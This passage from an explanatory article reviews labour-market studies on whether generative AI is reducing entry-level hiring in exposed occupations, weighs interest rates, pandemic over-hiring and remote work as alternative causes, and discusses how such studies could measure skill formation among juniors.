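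In the model, a firm can protect its training by giving juniors a fifth of the uncovered work to do unaided. This raises the training measure from 0.36 to 0.59 and lowers annual output by about 4%. Some employers may accept that loss. Catrinescu cites a report that IBM planned to triple its US entry-level hiring in 2026, partly to secure its supply of future senior staff.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

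The best-known data come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026, updated in August), which uses records from the American payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could help with or do.

Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three groups rose by about 10%. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall had been 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

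Several findings are consistent with AI taking over beginners' work. Firms hired fewer young people but did not lose or dismiss more of their young employees. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use Claude mainly to automate tasks, and did not appear where they use it mainly to support their own work. Employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations that depend on knowledge learned on the job.

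Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall. The ADP sample contains mostly larger firms, and a national survey gives a different result. From 2022 to 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed group fell behind the least exposed by 13 percentage points in the ADP data but by only 2 points in the survey, and the 2-point gap could be due to chance. In professional, information and financial services, however, the gap was 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. Many of the jobs in which beginners learn through routine office work are in these industries.

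Newer evidence on entry-level hiring is mixed. Figures collected by Catrinescu show that the job site Indeed had 7.5% fewer adverts for entry-level jobs in May 2026 than a year earlier, and 14.7% more for senior jobs. But in a survey that spring, American employers said they planned to hire 5.6% more new graduates than the year before.

### Firms that adopted AI and firms that did not

If AI is responsible, the decline should be larger in firms that use it. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested this in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), using LinkedIn CVs and job adverts covering 281,111 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, which 10,433 had done by March 2025.

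Junior employment at firms that adopted AI and at other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was down about 9% relative to the other firms. Senior employment at the adopters kept growing. As in the payroll data, the main cause of the junior decline was slower hiring. The juniors who remained were slightly more likely to be promoted.

The decline began in early 2023, before most of these firms had advertised for anyone to introduce AI, which makes it harder to attribute to AI adoption. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring because they expected AI to take over junior work. If those expectations were too high, the decline may be temporary. They also tracked junior employment relative to the date of each firm's first such advert. It began to fall about two quarters after the advert and was 8% lower after eight quarters,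 with no significant difference beforehand. This is better evidence for an effect of adoption, although an advert only roughly indicates when a firm started using AI.

The adverts also provide rare information about what beginners do. Firms that adopted AI removed the tasks most exposed to it from their junior adverts more than other firms did, though the difference is only borderline significant. Tasks that had mostly appeared in senior adverts did not move into junior ones. Up to early 2025, there was no sign that firms were replacing beginners' lost routine work with the harder work Catrinescu recommends.

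The strongest contrary evidence comes from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and office clerks, to official employment records up to December 2024. The number of early-career workers in exposed jobs fell in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use neither hired nor employed fewer of them than other workplaces did.

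The two studies may disagree because they measure different kinds of AI adoption. A firm that hires someone to build AI into its work has probably gone further than one that encourages staff to use a chatbot. The Danish records also end in 2024, and the American gap has widened since. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that firms without AI may also have cut hiring in anticipation of it, in which case comparing them with adopters would not show AI's effect on hiring. Still, the Danish result is a good reason to doubt that chatbot use itself caused the early decline.

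Danish chatbot users were also more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation, especially IT support. AI may be helping some newcomers into work they couldn't have done before, but the records don't measure how much they have learned.

Norway is a likely place for early effects to appear, since 35% of its workers used generative AI at work in 2025, compared with 15% across the European Union. Researchers there compared 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations more and less exposed to AI, before and after ChatGPT's release. The main conclusion in Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) is that AI has not pushed these young workers out so far.

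### Interest rates, the pandemic and remote work

Higher interest rates don't explain the payroll gap well. American rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and firms often hire less when rates rise. But young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed, and by 17.8 points after Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Their measure of sensitivity mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss some effects on office work, but the gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. Hosseini and Lichtinger likewise found no sign that unexpected rate changes affected junior employment more at adopting firms.

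Over-hiring during the pandemic explains more of the decline. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. Roughly 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise. Relative employment had returned to its 2018 and 2019 level by November 2022, so a return to normal can't explain the remaining 17 points.

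Remote work is harder to rule out as a cause. Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026) found in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand* that junior adverts fell more than senior ones in exposed occupations, but that this gap opened in 2021–22 and its trend did not change when ChatGPT came out. Differences in how well occupations suited remote work accounted for the gap. In the payroll data, a similar adjustment for remote work only reduces the 18-point fall to 15 points. The studies use different data, and it isn't clear which is closer to the truth. If remote work is the main cause, beginners are still losing chances to learn, but slowing the adoption of AI would not restore them.

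Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes the largest difference, cutting the 18-point fall to 9 points. Disruption to schools and universities during the pandemic may have left young graduates less prepared. But AI may also be best at replacing what people learn from books and lectures, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as a range and don't claim that AI caused either.

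### Why a count of jobs is not a measure of skill

Fewer junior jobs mean fewer chances to learn, but none of these datasets measures skill. Suppose a profession used to take on 1,000 beginners a year, and 40% of them, or 400, became experts. It now takes on 810. If better teaching and more interesting work raise the share to about 49%, the profession still gets 400 experts. If beginners rely on AI and the share drops to 30%, it gets 243. Employment records show the fall from 1,000 to 810 but not the share who become experts.

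That share could rise or fall. The call centre's novices improved faster with AI, and some of the routine work AI has taken over may have taught people little. But the developers who learned a new library with AI's help understood it less well.

To close this gap, researchers would have to follow people who enter the same profession in different years and give them the same tasks without AI after, say, two and five years. They would have to count these people as well as score them, because a firm that hires fewer beginners can pick stronger candidates, which may raise the average score even as the number of future experts falls. They would also need to include people who couldn't get a junior job, since some may have learned the work elsewhere.

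Catrinescu proposes recording how well juniors at a group of firms work unaided and how seniors spend their time, then following the firms through a major change in regulation. The new rules would create problems that were new to the AI tools, so firms that had stopped training people should struggle most.

People who started work in 2021 reached five years' experience this year. They gained most of it after ChatGPT's release, but they began without it, so testing them now would let researchers compare them with people who start in 2026.
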